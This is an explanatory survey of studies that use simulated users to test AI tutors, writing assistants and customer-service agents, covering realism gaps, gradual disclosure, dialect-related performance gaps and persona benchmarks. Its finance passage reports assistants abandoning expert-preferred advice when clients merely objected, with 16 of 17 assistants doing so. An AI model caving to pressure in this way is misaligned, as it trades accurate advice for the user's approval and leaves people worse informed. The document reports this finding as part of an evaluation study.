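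Even with the summary, GPT-4.1 reproduced fewer than one in five of the real student's errors. Without it, no simulated student reproduced more than about one in twelve. An evaluation with such students would rarely test how well a tutor finds and corrects a particular misunderstanding.

The correctness scores make prompting look better than it is. Most of the real students' answers were right, and so were most of the prompted models' answers, so the two often matched. A simulated student who never made a mistake would also score well.

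Fine-tuning mainly improved how the simulated students talked and what they did in each message. Prompted students asked for information too often, and too rarely went off topic or just acknowledged what the tutor had said. They also wrote too much, with GPT-4.1 averaging 10.9 words per message when given an example chat. Real students averaged 4.1, and the rewarded Llama model averaged 2.3. When a tutor asked whether a student was happy to enter an answer, the real student typed "yes", a fine-tuned model wrote "yes thank you", and GPT-5 mini wrote a punctuated sentence that also named its answer.

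But the fine-tuned models responded in much the same way whichever student they were playing, whereas some of the real students wrote at length, some barely replied, and some sounded helpless throughout. The reward didn't help with errors either, probably because the models so rarely produced the right error that there was little to reward.

Three people with experience of teaching or tutoring math checked 190 of the students' turns, without knowing which method had written each simulated message, and found the same pattern. The Oracle matched 12 of the 49 errors (24.5%), the rewarded Llama model 3 (6.1%) and the basic prompt 2 (4.1%), so the last two are practically the same. The Llama model matched the most dialogue acts (79.0%), and its language was the most similar to the students'. Their judgments also agreed well with the automatic measures.

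Nobody knows the highest possible score, because the same student might make a different mistake on another day, and so even a perfect copy wouldn't match every error. A simulated student also gets no credit for making the right error one message late. For both reasons, 18.7% is less bad than it looks, but neither explains why the fine-tuned students did so much worse than the Oracle. That gap is more probably because the conversation so far often doesn't show what a student is about to get wrong.

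The test also covered only the tutor each student really had, because every simulated message continued a conversation with that tutor. Scarlatos and colleagues therefore measured whether the simulated students resembled real ones with that tutor. They did not measure whether a different tutor would have changed both in the same way, which matters most for comparing tutors.

### What teachers noticed

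Teachers who have tutored simulated students describe similar problems. For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had helped create MathDial, a collection of 2,861 math tutoring conversations with a simulated sixth grader. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, played the student. It first wrote a wrong solution and then had to act as a student who believed it was correct.

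At the time, the 90 teachers who took part in MathDial had rated 79% of the conversations as typical of a sixth grader. The interviews were less favorable:

- Ten of the 12 teachers found the simulated students attentive, while their real classes also included children with little interest in being there.
- Eight said that they had seen no particularly strong emotions. Real students who are confused can be frustrated, afraid or embarrassed.
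- Eight said that some of their own students give up or go quiet when they are stuck. The simulated students always tried again.
- The teachers often found the language too complex and too technical for a child.

The simulated students' knowledge also sometimes jumped instead of growing gradually. Some dropped their solution as soon as the teacher questioned it, though a real student might have defended it. Others kept repeating the same wrong solution, which teachers mentioned in 51 of their 377 written comments and mostly found realistic. Both behaviors are a problem for testing tutors if they don't depend on the quality of the teaching, because a student who gives in at once makes a weak explanation look effective and one who never changes their answer makes a good explanation look useless.

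The rating of 79% may partly reflect how well the lessons went, since the teachers resolved the student's confusion in 83% of the conversations they called typical but in only 43% of the others. The student could therefore be rated as realistic and still be too easy to teach.

### Training a model on one student's record

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to build a separate simulated student for each real one. They first train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the pooled records of 100 to 200 students, so that it learns common mistakes and how answers change after an explanation. They then train a separate copy further on each student's own records. In math, this second stage uses only 153 examples per student.

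They did this for 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 math students, and tested each simulated student in two ways. The first test, behavioral fidelity, measures resemblance to the student:

- In chess, does it choose the move that the player made?
- In English, do its essays contain errors of the same kinds and in the same amounts?
- In math, does it pick the answer that the student gave, from four answers that students had actually given?

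The second test, guidance responsiveness, starts from a mistake the student made. The simulated student reads a tutor's guidance on the mistake and answers again, and it scores a point if the new answer is correct. These are the results out of 100:

| | Resemblance: GPT-5.4 | Resemblance: StudentSim | Response to guidance: GPT-5.4 | Response to guidance: StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 23.2 | 51.5 | 71.9 | 90.7 |
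| English writing | 51.4 | 56.2 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Math | 61.2 | 63.8 | 71.0 | 91.8 |

StudentSim imitated chess players well. Maia2, a model that predicts human moves from a player's rating, scored 45.4. In one position where three players had each made a different move, StudentSim predicted all three moves, while Maia2 predicted the same move for every player.

In math, the evidence is much weaker. Students in the full dataset got 61.6% of their first attempts right. If the test problems are typical, a model that always picked the correct answer would match students' answers about 62% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 61.2 and StudentSim 63.8, so neither result shows much ability to predict which problems a student will get wrong, or how.

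The second test has a more basic problem, because it compares the simulated student with the answer key, not with what the real student did after the same guidance. A simulated student who always corrects the mistake would score 100, although real students don't always understand an explanation. If real math students had corrected 70% of their answers, GPT-5.4 would have responded more realistically than StudentSim, despite its lower score.

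Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing these responses with real students' would take a controlled study. They chose the correct answer as the target because they want to use simulated students to train tutors, and a student who ignored all guidance would give a tutor nothing to learn from. Responding to guidance is a reasonable minimum requirement, but the test uses only guidance that points toward the right answer, so it can't show whether the simulated student would stay wrong after a poor explanation. The student in the invented example, who solved over 90% of problems with either tutor, could do very well on this test.

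As a trial, the researchers used the pooled version of StudentSim to train a chess tutor. The tutor earned a reward when its explanation led the simulated player to a better move. Eight competitive chess players then rated its explanations against those of two other tutors. One had no such training, and the other had trained with GPT-5.4 as the student:

| Chess tutor | Explanations without a seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Suited to the student (1–5) |
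|---|---|---|---|
| No training with a simulated student | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor did better on every measure, but its reward had two extra parts. One penalized explanations that misdescribed the board, and the other favored teaching through questions, the style the raters' imagined student preferred. The large gains in accuracy and suitability may come mostly from these parts rather than from a more realistic student. The study also doesn't show that anyone played better chess afterward, because the raters judged only the explanations.

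### What can a simulated student show about learning?

A simulated student can make a tutor look good simply because both rest on the same assumptions. Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, report an example from their own work. LEA is an AI tutor at Abertay University in Dundee that adjusts its help to the student's estimated mental effort, or cognitive load:

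$$\text{CL} = 0.5 + G + 4.5(1 - A) + 0.1Q + T$$

$G$ is the difficulty of the next topic from 0 to 1, $A$ is the share of the last four answers that were correct, and $Q$ is the number of interactions in a row. $T$ is 1 if the next task is open-ended and 0 otherwise. A student who has answered two of the last four questions correctly and faces an open-ended task of medium difficulty after ten interactions gets:

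$$0.5 + 0.5 + 4.5 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 10 + 1 = 5.25$$

On the researchers' scale from 1 to 9, this counts as a normal load. A real student with the same record might be overwhelmed, or bored and guessing, and the formula would give the same result either way.

Before any real students used LEA, the researchers tested it in 14,143 interactions with simulated learners. The formulas that generated these learners' internal states were of the same family as the tutor's own, so the tutor's estimates were bound to fit them. Rumble and colleagues call this "a circularity no purely synthetic evaluation can escape". Training simulated students on real records, as Yang and colleagues did, avoids this particular circularity because the students' behavior comes from outside the tutor.

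The researchers then offered LEA to a class of 41 master's students, eight of whom answered a survey. Two of them independently described its question-and-answer teaching as rigid and its encouragement as performative. The simulated learners couldn't have reported this, because they responded to encouragement according to set rules. The survey had only eight volunteers and didn't test what they had learned, so it can point to such problems but can't show how common they are or whether LEA works.

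Few studies of AI tutors get as far as measuring learning. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies of tutors based on language models and sorted them by the strongest evidence each one offers:

| Strongest evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| A single response or part of the system works | 12 |
| The teaching looks good | 49 |
| The student does better in the task or conversation | 17 |
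| Real students learn | 9 |
| Real students apply it to new material or remember it later | 1 |

Adak and colleagues stress that these levels don't rank the quality of the studies, many of which never set out to measure learning. But a test with simulated students can reach only the third level, however many lessons it includes, because the last two require real learners. Simulated students can still help show, for example, whether a tutor gives away the solution under pressure.

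The review calls for three kinds of evidence that a simulated student is realistic: it makes errors and asks for help as real students do, its ability matches theirs, and its behavior changes as theirs does when the tutor acts differently. A simulated student may be good enough for one purpose but useless for another. For example, one that finds the same questions hard that real students do could help set an exam, even if it reacts to hints in a way that no student would.

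Adak and colleagues conclude from studies with real students that these tutors can teach under some conditions. In a five-month high school trial, students whose practice problems adapted to their progress did better on an unassisted final exam than students who got a fixed sequence of problems. Ruffle&Riley, in which two AI agents talk a student through a lesson, made students more engaged, but they did not learn significantly more in the short term than students who only read the material.

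## What must a simulated user know and do to test a document assistant?

To test a document assistant, a simulated user must know what a real writer would know, reveal it gradually, and react to what each draft contains. Gradual disclosure is fairly easy to simulate, and it lowers assistants' scores considerably. Reacting to drafts is harder to simulate. Simulated users sometimes approve files that lack what they asked for, or ask at the start for things the real writer wanted only after trying a result.

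The writer of a letter supplies the content but forms some preferences only after seeing a draft, as with the thank-you note to a colleague. A letter, unlike a math problem, has no answer key for deciding which of two good versions is right.

### One letter, two ways of asking

Suppose a tenant wants to write to her landlord. She knows six facts: her heating stopped on January 3, she phoned about it the next day, an engineer came on January 9 and said the heating needed a new pump, she has heard nothing since, she has spent $85 on electric heaters, and she hopes to renew her lease in June. She also has three preferences: the letter should sound friendly, use the landlord's first name and stay under 150 words.

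One simulated tenant states all nine points in its first message. Another reveals them over five messages:

| Message | What the simulated tenant does | What a good assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a letter about the heating | Asks what happened instead of inventing dates |
| 2 | Gives the first four facts | Writes a draft |
| 3 | Objects that the draft sounds like a threat to sue | Softens the tone but keeps the dates |
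| 4 | Mentions the $85 and the lease | Works both into the letter |
| 5 | Asks for the first name and fewer than 150 words | Shortens the letter without losing a fact |

Both tenants could get the same letter. The one-message test shows whether the assistant can follow nine instructions at once and write well. The five-message test also shows whether it asks for missing facts, understands a vague complaint, and keeps the good parts of a draft while changing the rest.

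Assistants often break earlier work when they write code. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on programs whose requirements changed over eight messages. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost something that had worked, and later messages rarely restored it. A letter has no automatic tests to reveal such a loss, so the simulated tenant has to notice that the $85 has disappeared.

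The objection in message 3 must depend on the draft. If the assistant has already written a friendly letter, a real tenant has nothing to object to, and a simulated tenant that complains anyway penalizes the better assistant. The simulated tenant's instructions should therefore separate what it volunteers, what it says only if asked, and what it notices only in a draft. For example, if the assistant asks at the start how the letter should sound, this tenant might just answer "normal" and notice a problem with the tone only after reading a draft.

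### What gradual disclosure does to scores

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of revealing a request gradually. They split each of 600 complete requests from existing tests into pieces. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. An assistant that answers before the user mentions the melting will say 3 hours instead of 5.

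GPT-4o mini played the user. It could see all the pieces of the request but revealed at most one per message, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. For comparison, the researchers also gave the assistants each original request and, separately, all its pieces listed in a single message.

Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were on average 39% lower with gradual disclosure than with the original request. Listing the pieces in one message preserved 95.1% of the original score, so rewording explains little of the drop. Two of the tasks involved writing prose: a caption for a table of data and a summary of about 20 documents. These are the scores out of 100 for two of the strongest models:

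| Model and task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, caption | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, caption | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4.1, summary | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, summary | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The two models wrote captions about equally well with the original request, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with gradual disclosure. A developer who tested them only with complete requests would miss this difference.

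Laban and colleagues found that assistants often guessed the missing details, wrote a full answer too early, and then relied on it too much. Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised GPT-4o's score over four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 for the original requests. The earlier answers were still in the conversation and probably influenced the new one.

Gradual disclosure did no harm in a translation task where each message added two more sentences to translate. The assistant could translate the new sentences without changing the old ones. But a request to make a letter friendlier can require changes to every sentence.

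The results also varied a lot between runs. The researchers repeated each conversation ten times and compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. With gradual disclosure, the gap averaged about 50 points, more than twice the gap with the original requests. Part of this increase comes from the four tasks scored pass-or-fail, where an assistant that succeeds in six runs out of ten has a gap of 100 points. Even so, one simulated conversation per document is too few to judge an assistant.

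The problem has persisted in newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also found drops of at least 31%, but recovered 75% to 100% of the loss by training models for such conversations. Rewording can matter more in other tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same three conditions to questions that models answer from retrieved documents and found that both rewording and gradual delivery caused losses.

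We can't tell from these studies how large the drop would be for letters and blog posts. Laban and colleagues tested no creative writing, and their simulated user only supplied the next piece of information. They expect real conversations to go worse, because real users can misunderstand the assistant or give up. But a real user can also help by pointing out that a draft is wrong, so I'm not sure which effect would be larger.

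Their simulated user also never took anything back. If the tenant finds a receipt showing that the heaters cost $95, the assistant has to replace the old figure everywhere. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) gives an example in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated price after several revisions, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found a similar error in frontier models, which sometimes treated outdated content as still in force. To test for this, a simulated writer must sometimes correct or withdraw facts as well as add them.

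### Training an assistant on simulated writers

Developers might also use simulated writers to train better assistants. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CollabLLM*, training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give replies that lead to a better document later in the conversation. A question about tone can then score higher than an immediate draft, even though the question adds no text to the document.

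To score a reply $m$, they simulated three continuations of up to two more turns each and averaged the results. In simplified notation:

$$R(m) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left[D_i + I_i - \min(\lambda T_i, 1)\right]$$

$D_i$ measures how closely the document matches a target text, $I_i$ is a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant is, and $T_i$ is the length of the conversation in tokens (words or parts of words). For documents, $\lambda$ was 0.0001, so a 2,000-token conversation lost 0.2 points.

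GPT-4o mini played the writer. Its prompt contained a finished article as the target and instructions to make vague requests at first, mention preferences, make occasional mistakes and avoid copying the article. The simulated writer can compare each draft with the target, but it can't simulate a person discovering what they want, because the target is fixed from the start. The test also treats one article as the right result, whereas a real writer might be just as happy with a very different one.

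The researchers compared the trained assistant with the original model, and with the original model under a prompt to ask more questions. These are the results for 100 simulated writing tasks, using one of the four trained versions:

| Assistant | Match with target (BLEU) | Interactivity | Tokens written by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 46 | 2,490 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 62 | 2,180 |
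| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 92 | 2,000 |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences the document shares with the target. Another language model rated interactivity, and the table shows its ratings out of 100.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of these three assistants. Of the people who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. People also took 10.4% less time with CollabLLM. The gains carried over to real writers, but their size is uncertain. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 17.6-percentage-point difference in ratings is only about twice its standard error.

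The simulation was less accurate about the assistant that had only been prompted, not trained, to ask questions. With simulated writers, this assistant wrote 12% less text than the original model, which suggested it would save people time. But judging by the reported times, real people took about 6% longer with it than with the original model. One person complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A simulated writer can answer a repeated question without getting annoyed or losing time. One person who used CollabLLM also had to repeat information, so training hadn't fully solved the problem.

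A later study found that gains in simulation can disappear with real writers. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained two copies of a small assistant. One practiced with a model that they had prompted to play a user, and the other with a model that they had fine-tuned on real users' messages. They then followed Wu and colleagues' protocol with 283 people, who saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one after each message:

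| What the assistant practiced with | Score with its own simulated user, before and after training | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 68.5 → 88.5 | 50.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on real messages | 60.9 → 82.5 | 58.1% |

Both assistants improved by 20 points or more in simulation, but only the one trained with the fine-tuned model clearly improved when real people used it. A higher score from the simulated writer used in training is therefore weak evidence that real writers will prefer the assistant.

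This doesn't refute the CollabLLM result, which also came from training with a prompted user, because the two studies used different assistants, rewards and methods of human evaluation. Someone choosing between two replies may prefer a draft to a question, even if the question would have led to a better document.

Suh and colleagues also compared their two trained assistants on tasks from real conversations. The one that practiced with the fine-tuned model met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing and 10.2 points more in editing, but the two did not differ significantly in math or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in writing depends more on working with the user, while success in math depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve the problem.

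### What people do with the finished file

Real users open or try out what an assistant has made, then accept it or ask for changes. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues recorded this in sessions where people and AI agents made apps, designs and other files. For example, one person who wanted a payment card in 8K resolution looked at a version and wrote "please remove these stars from it".

People also revise choices they have already approved. One user accepted a Colombian voice for a voice assistant, had problems with it, and later asked for a Mexican voice that spoke a little faster. The simulated version of this user asked for a Mexican voice and faster speech as soon as the subject came up, so its agent never had to deal with the failed first choice.

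The way researchers build profiles helps explain this. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had a model write each profile from the whole session, including the final files, so the profiles could include wishes that the person formed along the way. In another session, the profile even listed two speech models as the user's requirements when the agent had proposed them. A profile of the tenant would have the same problem if it listed "friendly tone" without noting that she asked for it only after reading a stiff draft. If the profile recorded when each preference appeared and what prompted it, the simulated user could hold that preference back.

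Simulated users inspect files, but not always as people do. They have received the contents of text files, file details and summaries of errors. This is enough to check whether a letter mentions the $85, but not whether a poster looks cluttered. It also shows them details that an ordinary user would ignore. One real user with no coding background complained that the colors in an app weren't updating. The simulated version of that user named the faulty line of code and explained how to fix it. The equivalent with a letter would be rewriting a sentence for the assistant instead of saying that it sounds cold.

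A simulated user can be too helpful about how to fix a file and too lenient about whether it is finished, as with the missing YouTube logo and banner. The published sessions are selected examples, so they don't show how often either problem occurs with ordinary documents. A developer can check for leniency by giving the simulated tenant a letter that leaves out the $85 and seeing whether the tenant objects.

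## How much does an assistant's score depend on who is using it?

An assistant's success rate on the same tasks can differ by around ten percentage points between groups of users. Studies have found differences of roughly that size between models playing the user, between personalities given to the model, and between groups of real people. Only the differences between real people directly show that an assistant serves some people worse than others, while those between models may reveal nothing about the assistant.

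### Changing only the model that plays the customer

*Lost in Simulation* kept GPT-4o as the τ-bench agent and had four different models play the customer. These are the agent's success rates over three runs of all 115 shopping tasks:

| Model playing the customer | Success rate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
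| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The nine-point gap between the two Claude models is about three times its standard error, so it probably isn't luck. A developer who upgraded the simulated customer and the agent at the same time could easily credit the agent with this improvement.

It's less clear why Sonnet 4.5 was an easier simulated user. It may state requests more accurately, or it may have seen τ-bench's tasks during training, since Sierra had published them more than a year before the model's release. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations. They recommend reporting results with several user models, which at least shows how much scores depend on the choice of model.

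### Different people, same tasks

The study then had people play the customer on 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. Each person did two harder tasks and two easier ones. The American participants were either White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English or Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The study also recruited people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people.

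The last column shows the calibration error (the average gap between human and simulated success rates):

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
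| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two dialect groups is statistically significant. After allowing for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for speakers of AAVE. The gap grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, so the 19-point figure is a rough estimate.

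The differences between countries were not significant, but the study could easily have missed a real difference. It had about 160 conversations per country, so the difference between two countries has a standard error of at least five or six points.

We can't tell from this study whether dialect itself caused the gap. The two American groups differed in race as well as dialect, and the researchers classified people by how they said they spoke, not by how they wrote to the agent. The two groups' messages were almost identical on the measures the study reports, averaging 12.6 and 12.4 words, with 19.1% and 19.7% containing polite words. A developer who checked only such averages would not see that the agent was failing one group more often.

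A single simulated customer can't match both groups, because it gives only one success rate. Here that rate was 50%, because equal numbers of tasks were chosen at simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. On average, this is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. Sorting tasks by a few simulated runs adds some error, but it affects both groups, so it doesn't explain why the calibration error was so much larger for one of them.

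### Who made the mistake?

The agent's errors with simulated customers were different from its errors with people. This table shows the share of conversations with each type of error, and one conversation can contain several:

| Error | Simulated customers | Standard American English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, wrong details | 32.2% | 25.2% | 39.0% |
| Required action missing | 17.8% | 18.5% | 23.0% |
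| Unnecessary action | 5.6% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Required information missing or wrong | 31.4% | 16.2% | 15.5% |

The largest difference between the two groups of people was in the details of an action, such as which replacement item to send or which card to refund. The simulated customers exposed about twice as many cases where the agent failed to tell the customer something. A team that relied on simulation might therefore work on the agent's explanations when its users mostly needed it to get order details right.

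The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who had caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. People caused failures by misunderstanding things, being ambiguous, or carrying out only part of their instructions.

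But an agent can sometimes prevent a failure that starts with the user. If a customer who ordered two lamps asks to exchange "the lamp", a good agent would ask which one they meant. The categories also depend on the judgment of the researchers who designed the study.

### Telling the simulated customer to be someone else

When the researchers told the simulated customer to use polite words only once or twice per conversation, the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. The error for AAVE speakers may have fallen partly because the lower success rate was closer to the agent's rate with them, rather than because the simulated customer had become more like them.

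In another test, the researchers gave the simulated customer a name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. Yet the agent succeeded with 55.6% of the simulated Indian customers, further from the real figure of 46.2% than in the original simulation. The apparent improvement for India probably depends on how the researchers regrouped the tasks by difficulty after each change. Reducing politeness alone moved 11 of the 18 tasks to another difficulty level.

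All these results come from one agent, GPT-4o, working in one online shop. With only three tasks per level, a single odd task can noticeably change that level's result. A newer agent might have a smaller gap between dialects or none, and the study can't show whether the gap would be similar in tutoring or writing.

### The same problem with several personas

A simulation can vary the user much more systematically than a study with people. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 assistants 806 tasks in health, coding, math tutoring, finance, customer service and travel. For each task, several simulated users with different personas asked for help with the same problem, as did a neutral simulated user who knew the same facts but had no assigned personality. GPT-6 Luna played most of the users.

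Each persona has a card, hidden from the assistant, that describes the person and what they might want. In five of the six domains, every user of a given assistant starts with the same question and receives the same saved reply, so differences between their conversations can't come from one user getting a better first answer by chance.

Deng and colleagues score the task and the user's needs separately. A need counts only if the user expressed it and the assistant had a chance to respond. It earns 1 if the assistant met it, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not. For a conversation with $n$ such needs and credits $c_i$, the score is:

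$$\text{Needs} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

A student might ask for short explanations, a hint before each step, and plain words. An assistant that fully met the first request, did not meet the second, and partly met the third would score 50.

Here is how much the average task score differed between the best-served and worst-served type of user, in points out of 100:

| Domain | Tasks | Difference between users |
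|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 132 | 9.0 |
| Coding | 100 | 8.1 |
| Health | 200 | 7.0 |
| Finance | 97 | 3.1 |
| Math tutoring | 205 | 1.6 |

These are averages over all 20 assistants, and an individual assistant's score can vary much more. GPT-6 Astra completed 94.7% of customer-service tasks with self-doubting customers and 72.0% of the same tasks with customers who asked for reasons. Deng and colleagues singled this out as an unusually large gap.

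The figures for coding and finance probably also overstate the effect of the user on ordinary tasks. For finance, the researchers started with 361 questions and kept 97, which they chose mostly because different clients had led to different scores on them in earlier tests. They chose the coding problems partly for the same reason.

### Six kinds of math student

The task score in math tutoring records only whether the tutor's final solution is correct, and a strong model usually gets a school problem right no matter who asks. The small difference in scores therefore doesn't mean that tutors serve all students equally well.

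The math tasks come from three collections. Six students with personas and one neutral student attempted every problem, all with the same prior knowledge and the same initial difficulty. The personas included an anxious beginner, a frustrated learner and someone who checks every detail. In this table, the difference between students covers the six personas:

| Problems | Correct solutions | Needs score | Difference between students | Correct, but with a need not fully met |
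|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 from SimulatorArena | 99.2% | 89.6 | 1.2 points | 37.2% |
| 139 from US high-school competitions | 93.7% | 82.9 | 1.8 points | 54.0% |
| 29 olympiad-level proofs | 75.4% | 73.7 | 2.8 points | 68.3% |

The tutors were almost always right on the easiest problems, so the student's persona could hardly change the task score. Even on these problems, more than a third of the correct lessons left out some of the help the student had asked for.

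The tutors' most consistent problem was doing too much of the work. Three personas want a hint and then a chance to try the next step themselves, while the other three want to see the method first. Tutors scored 86.6 for meeting requests for a demonstration and 75.3 for hints. All 20 tutors were better at demonstrating, and the gap was the same when every student's lesson ended with correct mathematics. In one pair of lessons, GPT-6 Luna led both students to the same correct sum, but it gave the student who wanted a hint the entire setup, leaving only the final calculation.

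An individual tutor's score sometimes seemed to depend heavily on the student. GPT-5.5 reached a valid proof for 86.2% of the olympiad-level problems with a student who liked examples and 69.0% with a concise, independent one. This is a difference of five proofs, 25 compared with 20, based on one conversation per problem with each student. If the outcome had differed on only those five problems, all five would favor the same student by chance about one time in 16, and the researchers selected this example from many possible pairs. It would take repeated lessons to show that GPT-5.5 tutors one of these students worse.

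Math comparisons also vary in a way that the other domains avoid, because the student writes the first message in character and the tutor answers each student separately. One student may get a better lesson because of their persona, the wording of their opening question, or simply a better first reply. The gap between hints and demonstrations is more convincing because it appears across all 20 tutors and thousands of lessons.

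Longer lessons had lower needs scores. The average was 84.9 with two tutor replies and 71.0 with five or more. This difference, too, is mostly due to which tutors, problems and personas had longer lessons. It shrank from 14 points to 1.8 when Deng and colleagues adjusted for all three.

### Which assistant is best?

Assistants rank differently when they are scored on users' needs instead of on the task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average task score but came fifth for needs. GPT-6 Astra came third for tasks and first for needs, and GPT-6 Sol came 15th for tasks and second for needs. Across all 20 assistants, the rank correlation between the two average scores is about 0.50. It is about 0.68 in math, but in finance Deng and colleagues found no significant relationship.

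GPT-6 Sol's health consultations help explain how an assistant can rank so differently on the two measures. It scored 98.5 for meeting patients' requests but covered only 41.0% of what the doctor should have asked about. A patient who doesn't know that a symptom matters won't ask the doctor to cover it, so the omission doesn't lower the needs score.

In finance, doing what the user wants can make the advice worse. In one conversation, Astra recommended a put option (a contract that protects against falling prices), then withdrew the recommendation when the client objected without offering new facts. Its task score fell from 64.8 to 53.4, but it got full marks for meeting the client's needs. On the same question, 17 assistants began with the answer experts preferred, and 16 of them gave it up when challenged.

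The needs ranking calls for some caution. GPT models took the first four places, and GPT-6 Luna, which did most of the judging, may favor a style it shares with them. The number of conversations scored also differs between models. In coding, Astra's needs score covers 24 conversations, while the score for each of the two Gemini models covers all 600.

The ranking of assistants can also depend on the user. In health, Fable 5.1 covered more of the required questions than MiniMax M3 with an informed, talkative patient (64.0% versus 62.7%), but fewer with a private, impatient patient who knew little about medicine (58.3% versus 60.6%). These differences are small and may be due to chance.

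### One trait at a time

A persona combines several traits, so a low score doesn't show which one caused it. For example, the private patient is also impatient, has little medical knowledge and volunteers little information. Finding the cause requires changing one trait while keeping the others fixed.

Two pairs of health personas differ only in how much the patient trusts the doctor at first, and their average task scores differ by just 0.2 points. This doesn't show that trust is unimportant, because the simulated patients may not have acted on their assigned level of trust. The guarded patient showed its assigned traits on only 18% of the occasions when it could have.

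Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *ECom-Bench*, varied three traits in every combination. Qwen-Max played customers of an online shop selling furniture and appliances, and GPT-4o was the agent. These were its success rates on 20 tasks:

| Customer | Clear | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and patient | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Angry and patient | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| Calm and impatient | 48.1% | 45.0% |
| Angry and impatient | 46.6% | 40.0% |

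Averaged over the other two traits, vagueness lowered the agent's success rate by about 8 points, impatience by 6 and anger by 2. But each trait's effect depended on the others. Impatience lowered the success rate by 10 points with a calm, clear customer and did not change it with a calm, vague one. A developer who tested impatience only with clear customers would overestimate its effect with other customers.

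The evidence is weak, though. By a rough calculation, even the effect of vagueness would be less than twice its standard error if each combination had three runs per task. Wang and colleagues also chose these 20 tasks because personas affected them strongly.

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) also reports that small increases in a user's impatience, incoherence or skepticism can sharply lower the performance of agents that do well in standard tests. An impatient student, for example, might answer "just tell me" after a tutor's first hint. The tutor then has less information about what the student understands and fewer turns to find out.

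*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with conversations between people and the same AI agents, in situations where the two sides' goals partly conflicted. The simulations represented users' personalities fairly well but may have missed how sensitive people were to the AI's own traits.

### Does it matter how a person writes?

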